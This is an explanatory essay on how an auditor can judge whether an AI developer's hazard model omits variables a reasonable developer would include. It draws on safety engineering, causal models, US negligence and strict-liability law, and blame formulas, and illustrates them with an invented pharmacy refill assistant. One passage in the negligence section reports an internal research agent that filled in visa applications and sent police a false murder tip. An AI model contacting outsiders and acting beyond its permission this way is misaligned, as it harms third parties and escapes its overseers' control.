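# Auditing whether an AI developer's hazard model left out variables a reasonable developer would include

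## What a hazard model contains and how it can be incomplete

Before a company releases an AI system, its staff usually try to work out how the system could hurt people. They record their conclusions in a hazard model, which describes the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to those losses, the causes of those hazards, and the safeguards against them. An outside auditor applying the reasonable-developer standard checks whether the hazard model omits anything that a competent and careful developer would have included. To do this, the auditor needs a fairly exact idea of what belongs in a hazard model and of the different ways something can be missing from it.

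### What a developer writes down

Most of the vocabulary for hazard models comes from safety engineering, which developed around aircraft, chemical plants and reactors. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from losses, which are outcomes that the people affected regard as unacceptable, such as a death, an injury or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the conditions around it are bad enough. The two need separate names because designers control only the hazard. Engineers at a nuclear plant can control whether radioactive material is released, but not the wind or the distance to the nearest city, which also affect how many people a release would kill. The release is therefore the hazard, and the deaths are the loss. The system boundary separates the system from its surroundings,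 and the handbook advises drawing it around the parts over which the designers have some control.

Other authors use "hazard" more loosely. For example, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, uses it to mean a "potential source of harm". The narrower sense suits an audit better because it refers to a state that someone could have looked for.

A full record also covers the causes of each hazard, the safeguards, and the developer's assumptions about users and setting, for instance that a trained person will read the output before acting on it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) lays this out as a table, with columns for the source of the hazard, the event that triggers it, the users involved, any legally protected characteristic at stake, the assets exposed and the potential effects. *The Role of Risk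 Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also recommends scenarios that trace the path from an initiating event, through every condition and every safeguard that holds or fails, to the harm.

AI developers have often written down much less than this. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), leading developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 10 per cent for building and publishing risk models for all its risk areas, as partial credit for two vague phrases. An auditor may therefore have to piece the hazard model together from scattered documents before checking what it leaves out.

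### Variables and arrows

Redrawing the record as a causal model makes a gap easier to identify. A causal model consists of variables, which are features of the world that can take different values, and arrows from each variable to the ones it helps determine. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses the example of a forest fire. L is 1 if lightning strikes, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. Each is otherwise 0. Arrows run from L and MD to FF, and an equation specifies exactly how FF depends on them. If either source can start the fire, FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, FF = min(L, MD).

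Halpern calls a variable endogenous if the model's equations determine its value and exogenous if factors outside the model do. The humidity that led to the lightning and whatever motivated the arsonist are exogenous. A causal model is a pair (S, F). S lists the exogenous variables, the endogenous variables and the range of values each can take. F contains one equation for each endogenous variable. To answer a what-if question, the analyst replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value, leaves the other equations unchanged and works out what follows.

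Under Halpern's definition, only endogenous variables, whose values are determined within the model, can be causes. If a model of a forest fire omits oxygen or treats it only as background, nobody using the model can conclude that oxygen caused the fire. That is sensible for an ordinary forest but might be a mistake for a fire on Mount Everest, where oxygen is scarce. Likewise, if the model has no variable for unattended campfires, nobody using it can conclude that a campfire caused the fire, regardless of the evidence.

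A missing variable can also lead to wrong conclusions about the remaining variables. In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. If the model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws count as causes. Once the modeller adds variables for whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts. An audit of a hazard model is likewise an argument about which model is right. Halpern offers no technique for settling that question, but considers it a merit of the approach that it moves the argument there.

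### An invented example: the prescription assistant

In this invented example, a developer builds an AI assistant for a chain of pharmacies. Patients use it to request refills of prescribed drugs, and the assistant either approves each request or passes it to a pharmacist. The developer's hazard model includes one loss, injury to a patient from the drug, and one hazard, dispensing a refill that conflicts with the patient's other drugs, allergies or dose limit. The safeguard is the pharmacist. The causal model has seven variables.

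| Variable | What it records | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The drug the patient asks for | None: taken as given |
| Current drugs | The other drugs on the patient's record | None: taken as given |
| Dose | The strength and daily amount | None: taken as given |
| Allergies | The drug allergies on the record | None: taken as given |
| Assistant's decision | Approve, or pass to a pharmacist | Request, current drugs, dose, allergies |
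| Pharmacist's check | Release or refuse, for requests the assistant passes on | Assistant's decision, request, current drugs, dose, allergies |
| Patient harm | Whether the drug injures the patient | Request, current drugs, dose, allergies, assistant's decision, pharmacist's check |

Under Halpern's rule, an analyst who wants to ask whether the dose caused an injury has to give the dose its own equation, which copies the dose's value from a background variable.

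The example resembles a real system but is simpler. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot run by the company Doctronic, in which an AI agent handles renewals for 192 drugs and doctors review its output for the first 250 patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled substances or changing treatment plans. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The doctors' review therefore mattered as a safeguard for roughly one recommendation in eleven, although the sample was small and the doctors were Doctronic's own.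 The pilot also shows how much a safety claim can depend on an assumption about users. When outside testers found vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, the Office answered that the guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users".

### How a model can be incomplete

Some of the best-documented gaps come from a Danish chemical plant. In *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (1982), Taylor, Hansen and colleagues analysed a new methanol unit while engineers were still designing it, then recorded the problems found during construction and start-up that the analysis had missed. Several of the examples below come from their study.

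| What is missing | Where the gap sits in the causal model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A loss | No outcome variable for it | A model that counts only bodily injury has no place for psychological harm |
| An affected group | The outcome variable covers too few people | A factory counts its own operators and forgets the families who live downwind |
| A cause | No variable for it | The methanol analysis ignored the height of components, and liquid flowed back from a riser and escaped through a pump |
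| An interaction between listed causes | The variables are there but the equation is wrong | Wet wood needs lightning and a match together, so an analyst who tests each alone records no fire |
| A range of values | The variable has too few possible values | A cut-off stopped the filling of a drum at 100 kg, but the scale ran on to 107 kg, where a second press of the button restarted the filling |
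| Surroundings, because the boundary is too tight | The variable lies outside the model | A check at the edge of the methanol unit exposed a single controller fault that could release boiling methanol |

Some of these gaps lead to further omissions. Under STPA, the analyst traces every hazard to at least one loss, so leaving out a loss also leaves out every hazard that leads only to that loss. This is one reason it matters who decides which types of hazard to include, a question *Clear, Compelling Arguments* raises about regulators and safety arguments. Gaps in interactions and ranges are harder to spot. A hazard model can name every relevant variable and still contain the wrong equation, and an auditor who only compares two lists of names will approve it.

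### Omissions, exclusions and underrated risks

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) describes a risk analysis as a table in which each row lists a scenario (s), its probability (p) and its consequence (x). The table helps separate three complaints that people conflate when they say a developer "missed" something. An omission is a row that nobody wrote. An exclusion is a row that the developer considered and left out for a recorded reason. An underrated risk has a row, but its probability is set too low.

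The methanol plant provides an example of each. The height of components was an omission. The strength of vessels and steelwork was an exclusion. Taylor and colleagues did not check it, and wrote that such checks are already a well-standardised part of normal plant design. Blockage of the condenser by frozen product was an underrated risk. The team had discussed it and judged it minor, partly because they expected the cooling water to stay above the product's freezing point. The water was sometimes colder than that, and blockages happened more often than anyone had predicted.

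Some cases in real records are harder to classify. The controller fault in the table above had come up as a general problem in an earlier meeting. Someone wrote it on an action sheet in ambiguous words, and the engineers made partial changes but never fully solved it. This was neither an omission nor an exclusion, because the team had recorded the problem but not finished fixing it. A team may also discuss a hazard, dismiss it for a good reason and write nothing down. An auditor who has only the documents can't distinguish this from a hazard the team never thought of.

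US nuclear regulation rests on similar distinctions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) guidance on uncertainty in risk analysis separates doubtful probabilities from missing contributors to risk, and calls the second problem completeness uncertainty. It then divides missing contributors into those the analysts know they left out and those they do not know about. For example, analysts may know that a plant has no earthquake analysis, or that its model omits fires started by earthquakes because a full model would cost too much. For a known gap, the operator can extend the model or run a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing piece does not matter much. Neither remedy works on unknown gaps, so for those the regulator relies on safety margins, several layers of protection and monitoring. The NRC does not apply the distinction consistently, because its examples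 of known gaps include phenomena whose "potential existence has not been recognized".

An auditor can test the developer's reason for excluding a variable, and may find it poor. If the developer omitted the variable without considering it, there is no reasoning to test, so the auditor can only judge whether the developer should have thought of it.

### Why nobody can show that a model is complete

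Taylor and colleagues proposed two measures of completeness, which are the share of potential risk sources that an analysis finds and the share of the actual risk, measured as expected loss, that those sources account for. They recognized that calculating either share requires knowing the total, and that anyone who knew the total would not need the analysis. Later researchers have found ways to estimate how much an analysis misses, but such an estimate does not prove that nothing was missed.

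Kaplan and Garrick imagined a critic of reactor safety studies who objects that any list of scenarios is finite while reality is not, and who worries about the scenarios nobody thought of. They agreed that the list is incomplete, but argued that this doesn't count against reactors in particular, because a risk analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. They also suggested adding a row called "other" to the table for every scenario not yet listed, and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. That evidence always includes the fact that no scenario in the row has happened yet, since any that had would be listed separately.

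The "other" row makes the list logically complete but does not identify what the row contains. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, argues that this problem still lacks an adequate solution, because no one knows how much probability the row deserves and people tend to give it too little. He adds that some possibilities arise only after the analysts meet, sometimes because other people react to the analysis. The problem is worse for AI systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls it infeasible to list every hazard before operation, since developers discover new capabilities and risks only once they test a system in deployment-like conditions.

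Some engineers think this pessimism goes too far. In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) reduces the matter to two questions: "Have you thought of everything?" and, if so, how do you know? A team can sometimes answer them mathematically, by proving that a detailed design meets every requirement in its specification, but no proof can show that the specification contains the right requirements. In a mailing-list debate, *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, Ladkin (2016) found it "very odd" that people call completeness impossible when any decent method includes a test of relative completeness. Another participant, Drew Rae, whom Ladkin quoted the next day, replied that such a test gives a definite answer only if the analyst has a complete causal model of the system and keeps it accurate. The two positions are compatible. A team can sometimes achieve completeness within a stated class.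 For example, it can list every possible operator error, because an operator can do only so many things to a plant. But the team can't achieve completeness with respect to the world, because nothing guarantees that its classes cover everything in it.

J.R. Taylor, who led the methanol study, had already set a more modest target. Taylor (1981) wrote in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which "remain uninvestigated". An auditor can use this standard because it concerns what the developer did, such as whether anyone looked for operator errors or faults at the boundary, rather than everything that might happen. The methanol report comes close to meeting it. The report lists the types of problem that its methods routinely overlooked, such as pipes that act as storage vessels, and recommends choosing the boundary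 by asking "What hazards are we omitting, and why".

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives similar advice for AI testing. It reviewed 210 benchmarks, found only two that dealt with entirely unforeseen behaviour, and recommended that each benchmark state which types of risk it covers and which it excludes. Such a statement cannot include a type of hazard that nobody has named yet. Disclosing an exclusion also does not excuse a developer for failing to look for a hazard that any competent rival would have looked for first.

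## What negligence law expects a developer to foresee

US courts have long decided whether someone should have foreseen a danger, mostly under negligence law, which lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever caused the injury by failing to take reasonable care. Judges built this law case by case, and each state has its own version. The reasonable-developer standard takes its main idea from negligence, along with most of the arguments about what that idea means, but an auditor is not bound by negligence law and can call an omission unreasonable before anyone is hurt. Courts have had few chances to apply those arguments to AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found little if any case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose models.

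### The steps of a claim

The plaintiff, the person suing, must show that the claim is more than 50 per cent likely to be true. According to *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024), lawyers usually divide the claim into four or five elements. The invented prescription assistant shows how a missing variable can matter to each of them. Its hazard model covers the patient's request, other drugs, dose and allergies, but not kidney function. Suppose a patient whose kidneys have started to fail asks for a refill of a drug that the kidneys normally clear from the body. The assistant approves the request, the drug builds up in the patient's blood, and the patient ends up in hospital.

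| Element | Who usually decides | Question about the missing variable |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Judge | Did the developer owe care to patients like this one? In many states, this depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable |
| Breach | Jury | Would a reasonable developer have considered kidney function? |
| Factual cause | Jury | Would the patient have escaped injury if the developer had considered it? |
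| Proximate cause | Jury | Is the injury of the same general kind as the risk that made the omission careless? |
| Injury | Jury | Did the patient suffer a kind of harm for which courts award compensation? |

A plaintiff can prove an obvious omission and still lose on factual cause. If the pharmacy has no kidney results for the patient, the developer can argue that an automatic check would have had no data to use. The plaintiff can reply that a developer who had considered kidney function would have sent every request for a drug whose safety depends on it to the pharmacist. They then disagree about which safeguard the developer would have added and whether it would have worked.

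A negligence claim requires an injury, so carelessness that does no damage is not enough. Courts readily compensate bodily harm and property damage, but often dismiss claims for purely financial loss. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) describes an internal Anthropic research agent that tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The applications were incomplete, so officials never processed them, and the police system flagged the tip as spam. Without an injury, nobody could bring a negligence claim, but an auditor would still want to know whether Anthropic's hazard model included an agent contacting outsiders without permission.

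### Where courts test foreseeability

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that foreseeability comes up separately under duty, breach and proximate cause. The best-known dispute about where it belongs is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard knocked down a package of fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, a bystander some distance away. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have predicted harm to someone standing where she was. William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a general duty of care and that a jury should consider foreseeability later, under proximate cause.

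State courts still disagree about whether judges should consider foreseeability when deciding if a duty exists. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed it from that stage, on the grounds that judges often misuse it there and that it depends on facts a jury should weigh. Most states have kept it. In New York, for instance, judges look closely at the circumstances of each case before they recognize a duty, so a plaintiff may have to show that the harm was foreseeable before a jury hears the evidence.

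At the breach stage, jurors consider how likely an injury seemed, how severe it could be and what precautions were available, not whether the defendant could have predicted the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. They were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Likewise, two developers who leave kidney function out of identical assistants are equally careless, even if only one assistant ever serves a patient with failing kidneys. Jurors must also judge the defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time, and set aside what they learned from the accident.

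Once a jury has found carelessness, proximate cause limits how far the defendant's responsibility extends. The plaintiff can still lose if the type of injury was unforeseeable, if it came about through an unexpected chain of events, or if the victim was outside the group the defendant put at risk. Courts have sometimes called harm foreseeable despite a strange chain of events. In one old case that Abungu cites, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it struck a passenger in a second crash. In another, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while workers were removing the taxi.

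### Describing the harm broadly or narrowly

Those railway and taxi cases could easily have gone the other way. Almost any accident is foreseeable if the description is broad enough, and almost none is if it includes every detail. The pharmacy injury can be described in at least three ways:

- The assistant may injure someone by malfunctioning.
- The assistant may approve a drug that is unsafe because of a condition it does not check.
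- The assistant may approve this drug for a patient whose kidneys began to fail after the last appointment, because the pharmacy stores kidney results in a file that the assistant never opens.

Any developer could foresee the first, and hardly any could foresee the third. Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms, and developers to describe the exact chain of events and call it too remote or novel. The description the court accepts may decide the case.

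Several scholars favour describing the harm broadly. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that negligence requires only the category of harm to be foreseeable, so an AI system's unpredictability is no defence. Everyone knows, he reasons, that the system will make errors and roughly what harm those errors could do. His argument rests partly on the claim that current systems are limited to specific tasks with easily identified harms, such as a wrong analysis or a car crash, and he accepts that more autonomous agents could weaken it. The agent that contacted the Philadelphia police is already a poor fit for this account of current systems, because its mistakes had little to do with any single task whose risks a developer could list.

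Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, reaches a similar conclusion about proximate cause. As Abungu reports it, Weil wants courts to hold liable developers who could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Weil recognizes that foreseeability is very uncertain for some failures, including complex cases of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

Courts probably won't settle on one level of description. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "a somewhat nebulous and pliable concept", and observe that judges sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay. States already disagree on whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings, and they could also disagree on whether AI developers are liable when other people misuse their systems. Many developers publicly warn about serious misuse,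 which may make it harder for them to argue later that nobody could have expected it.

### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu's article gives a reason for resolving this doubt in the plaintiff's favour. He argues that the opacity and autonomy of AI systems result from what he calls abstraction choices, whereas many legal scholars treat them as facts of nature that make fault hard to prove. Engineers abstract when they define a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. The definition of a coffee machine, for example, includes water, beans and coffee but not where the water comes from. When AI developers choose large neural networks over decision trees or written rules, they gain accuracy but give up the ability to follow the system's reasoning. When they train a system by rewarding results, they give up control over how it achieves them. Abungu concludes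 that developers should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that they engineered.

He considers three replies:

- **Opacity is intrinsic to complex systems.** Abungu answers that broader design choices could reduce it considerably.
- **Companies already invest heavily in making their models easier to interpret.** He regards this work as an attempt to repair a problem that they created by putting performance first.
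- **The whole industry builds systems this way.** Courts have often found that an entire industry's custom fell short of reasonable care.

Abungu's answer on intrinsic opacity is his weakest. A decision tree cannot hold a conversation or plan a week's work, so for many products the choice is between an opaque system and none. He nearly concedes this when he writes that the risks of abstraction are inseparable from its benefits. He therefore does better at explaining why developers should bear the cost of surprises than at showing which ones a careful developer would have prevented.

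His proposal is narrower than the argument might suggest. It covers only personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents, in claims against the companies that developed them, and it has three parts:

1. Courts should keep the existing rules wherever these already help plaintiffs.
2. At the duty stage, judges who now examine the facts closely should instead treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable. Where judges already presume a duty, only extraordinary policy reasons, such as national security, should defeat it.
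3. Juries should go on examining the detailed facts under breach and proximate cause.

Abungu illustrates this with a hospital whose scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. Under a fact-specific test of duty, the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular error, and a judge could dismiss the case before trial. Under Abungu's rule, the case would reach a jury, which would decide whether the developer had been careful.

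The proposal's effect would depend on how often judges dismiss cases at the duty stage. Abungu considers that stage the most serious obstacle for plaintiffs, whereas Choi describes duty as a non-issue in most negligence cases. Developers could still argue that the path to the injury was too strange, but they would make that argument to a jury under proximate cause, which is where Weil wants courts to change their approach.

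The tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raise a deeper objection to removing foreseeability from duty altogether. They argue that it is unreasonable to make people responsible for preventing injuries they cannot foresee, and that doing so will not make anyone more careful. Abungu answers that juries would still consider foreseeability at the later stages. He adds that compensation matters as well as precaution, and that developers might respond with more transparent designs.

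The broad reading has a drawback, because if every injury by an agent counts as foreseeable, foreseeability no longer separates careful developers from careless ones. A company that searched for hazards for a year and a company that searched for an afternoon could both foresee that their agent might hurt someone somehow. Only the breach element would then distinguish them, as Abungu intends.

Hazard models have the same problem. A developer could write one row, "the assistant injures a patient", and claim to have covered everything. An auditor could then cite the same row as proof that the developer foresaw every later accident. The row is useless for both purposes because it gives nobody anything to check. The middle description in the pharmacy example works better. A developer who reads "a condition it does not check" will ask which conditions those are, and will soon consider kidney function.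 This description is narrow enough to suggest a precaution without requiring anyone to predict the exact sequence of events.

### The cost of looking and the cost of fixing

Once the harm has a usable description, the question under breach is how much effort the developer owed. The best-known answer comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner was careless to leave it unattended. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is a breach if

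B < P × L.

Herbosch applies the same reasoning to AI. Relying on an agent without further training or supervision may be acceptable if the training or supervision would cost far more than the improvement is worth, but not if it would be cheap.

The formula gives the wrong answer if P comes from the developer's own hazard model. Leaving a hazard out of the model in effect sets P to zero, so no precaution against it seems worth taking. P must therefore be the probability that a reasonable developer would have assigned. The developer in the pharmacy example did not know about the hazard, so the precaution to assess is a search for it, which has to come before any repair.

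Suppose a specialist pharmacist could review the assistant's drug list for $30,000 and would find any serious hazard in it. Fixing the hazard would cost another $200,000 and remove the danger completely. If left unfixed, it has a 10 per cent chance of causing injuries worth $10 million. These figures are invented. The table compares a hazard the developer already knows about with two cases in which it must decide whether to look.

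| | Known hazard | Search with a 20% chance of finding a hazard | Search with a 3% chance of finding a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden (B) | $200,000 to fix it | $30,000 + 20% of $200,000 = $70,000 | $30,000 + 3% of $200,000 = $36,000 |
| Probability of injury (P) | 10% | 20% × 10% = 2% | 3% × 10% = 0.3% |
| P × L | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| Breach if the developer does nothing? | Yes | Yes | No |

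With these figures, the search is worth its cost if the chance of finding a hazard is above 3.75 per cent. Below that, a developer who didn't search was not careless under Hand's formula, even if the hazard later injured someone. An auditor who compared only the $200,000 fix with the $1 million expected loss would wrongly find that developer careless.

The formula can also count against a developer who argues that this hazard was too unlikely to look for. The review would have covered every drug on the list, so the relevant figure is the chance of finding at least one serious hazard. That chance may be high even if each hazard is improbable.

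Real figures are much less certain than these, and some scholars reject the method. Keating, whose work Abungu also discusses, argues that physical harm is special because it takes away people's ability to act. He thinks tort law should require people to prevent it as far as is reasonably possible, not only when prevention is worth the money. By that standard, the developer with a 3 per cent chance of finding something might still have had to pay for the review.

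### An expert's knowledge and a duty to test

The formula's result depends heavily on the chance that a search would find something. A developer who knows nothing about kidneys might honestly put that chance near zero. US law does little to excuse makers for this kind of ignorance. The American Law Institute's Restatements, which summarize the law for judges, address the point in two places. Under section 12 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on physical and emotional harm, courts consider a person's above-average skills or knowledge when deciding whether that person took reasonable care. A comment to section 2 of the volume on product liability adds that sellers must do reasonable testing before marketing a product. Courts then treat a seller as knowing whatever such testing would have revealed.

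A leading case is *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products* (1973). Clarence Borel had worked with asbestos insulation for over 30 years and developed fatal lung disease. A federal appeals court held the manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert, so they had to keep up with scientific discoveries, test their products, and test more dangerous products more thoroughly. Research on the dangers of asbestos dust had existed for decades, yet no manufacturer had tested how its products affected the workers who used them.

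The two obligations cover different gaps in a hazard model. Pharmacists and drug labels already warn that some drugs are dangerous for people with weak kidneys, so a developer with an expert's knowledge would include kidney function without running any test. But no reference book would mention that this particular assistant misreads requests written in Spanish, so the developer would have to test it to find out.

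*Borel* was a product liability case, and courts have not settled whether AI systems are products. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts usually did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. Abungu sees courts becoming more open to the idea and cites a 2025 decision in a Florida case against the chatbot company Character Technologies. Ordinary negligence leads to a similar standard even if AI systems are not products. Choi writes that everyone who builds AI models, from unpaid hobbyists to paid experts, would have to know what a reasonably prudent model builder knows. Not knowing a commonly used technique would be no excuse, but they would not have to adopt research not yet established in practice.

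Choi also considers a more lenient rule, under which courts would judge AI developers by the accepted customs of their profession, as they judge doctors and lawyers. A developer could then follow a minority school of thought without being negligent. Herbosch expects courts to hold AI developers to a high professional standard, but notes that courts have hesitated to hold programmers to one.

It is less clear how much testing is enough. Herbosch starts with how well the system performs its intended task, but there is no single measure of that. A tool that reads medical scans can miss a tumour or flag a healthy patient. Missing a tumour is usually worse, yet a tool that flags too many healthy patients is of little use. At some point, the cost of more training and testing exceeds the benefit.

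Testing an AI system only on its intended task may also miss abilities that nobody designed. The Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, has recommended that Congress create a duty to test for such emergent capabilities, including the ability to act as an agent, which suggests that the existing duty to test does not clearly cover them.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution, so the outcome of a lawsuit would not depend on whether its hazard model left out a hazard or whether the omission was excusable. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay for any injury the animal causes. Courts apply the same rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts are generally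 reluctant to add to the list, and they seldom apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control.

The case for extending strict liability to AI rests partly on the limits of negligence law. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few companies keep the records of design, training and safety decisions to themselves.

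The institute's bill would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted unexpectedly. Foreseeability would matter in one situation, when a company releases a model's weights (the numbers needed to run or modify it). The company would then be strictly liable for later uses only if the catastrophe was reasonably foreseeable. The patient with failing kidneys would have to rely on existing law, because one injury is far below the bill's threshold.

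Choi doubts that strict liability would make developers more careful. In theory, developers who must pay for the harm their systems cause will use their superior knowledge to prevent it. But if they do not know how to prevent it at a reasonable cost, liability only penalizes them for releasing the system. Choi accepts that critics who think AI is not ready for release may want that penalty.

Kahn objects that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Strict liability is also limited because a company can't pay damages larger than its total resources, so a developer has little financial reason to prevent catastrophic harm beyond that amount.

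Congress considered several liability proposals in 2026, and most kept some test of fault. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) describes the earlier AI LEAD Act as combining claims for negligent design and failure to warn with strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects. A discussion draft from March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would create a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were debating a duty to design AI products in a way that prevents catastrophic risks, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

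Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) covers a hearing on 30 September at which the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability. The chairman, Josh Hawley, preferred to make companies liable for reckless design. By the next day, Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill on civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

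Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence because it usually means ignoring a known or obvious danger. If liability required recklessness, a developer who never thought of a hazard might escape it, while one who recorded the hazard and did nothing might not. That could discourage companies from keeping thorough hazard models.

In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

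Other politicians oppose new liability rules. Several Republicans at the September hearing worried about falling behind China. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework that urges Congress to avoid open-ended liability and not to blame developers when others misuse their tools. The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new regulation, but experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2 December 2026) still found essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers.

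## Measuring blame against the model a developer should have had

Several computer scientists have proposed formulas that combine a causal model, an action and a set of beliefs into a number between 0 and 1, which measures how much the person or organisation that acted is to blame for the outcome. Because the beliefs are a separate input, an auditor can do the calculation twice, first with the beliefs the developer had and then with those a reasonable developer would have had.

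### Responsibility when nobody is uncertain

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, begin with cases in which all the facts are known. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, every voter is a cause of the victory under their definition, and so is each of the six winning voters in a 6–5 election. Yet a single vote seems to matter more when the result is close. They therefore count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the vote in question. If the smallest such number is k, the degree of responsibility is

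dr((M, u), X = x, φ) = 1/(k + 1).

M is the causal model, u is the context (the values of the exogenous variables), X = x is the action and φ is the outcome. If the action is not a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0. In the 6–5 election, each winning vote already decides the result, so k is 0 and each winning voter has a degree of responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote decided the result, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6.

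This number is a poor guide to fault when two people do wrong at once. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Each thrower has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but, as Chockler and Halpern point out, American tort law lets the owner recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. Similarly, if a hazard model has two gaps and either alone would have injured the patient, an auditor should be wary of discounting the blame for either, since neither gap makes the other more excusable.

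### Blame when the agent is uncertain

Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, the rest hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, although all ten did the same thing with the same beliefs. Chockler and Halpern give each of them a degree of blame of 1/10. They define blame as expected responsibility, averaged over the situations that the agent (whoever acts) considered possible beforehand:

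db(K, Pr, X←x, φ) = Σ dr((M_X←x, u), X = x, φ) × Pr((M, u))

The sum runs over every situation (M, u) in K.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the case of a doctor who prescribes a drug |
|---|---|---|
| (M, u) | A situation, made up of a causal model and a context | How the drug works, and whether this patient has high blood pressure |
| X←x | The action, which sets X to the value x | Giving the drug |
| φ | The outcome | The patient's death |
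| K | The situations the agent thinks possible before acting | Every combination the doctor has in mind |
| Pr | The probability the agent gives to each situation | How likely the doctor thinks each combination is |
| M_X←x | The model once the action has fixed the value of X | The same model with the drug given |

K and Pr together make up the agent's epistemic state. Suppose Suzy thinks four situations equally likely before she throws: the bottle is already broken, Billy's rock will hit at the same moment as hers, hers will hit first, or Billy will not throw. Her degrees of responsibility in the four are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5/8.

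A marksman who is wrongly certain that he is firing blanks has a responsibility of 1 but, judged by his own beliefs, a blame of 0. If auditors always used the agent's own beliefs, a developer who was wrongly certain that its system was safe would also have a blame of 0.

### The doctor and the three epistemic states

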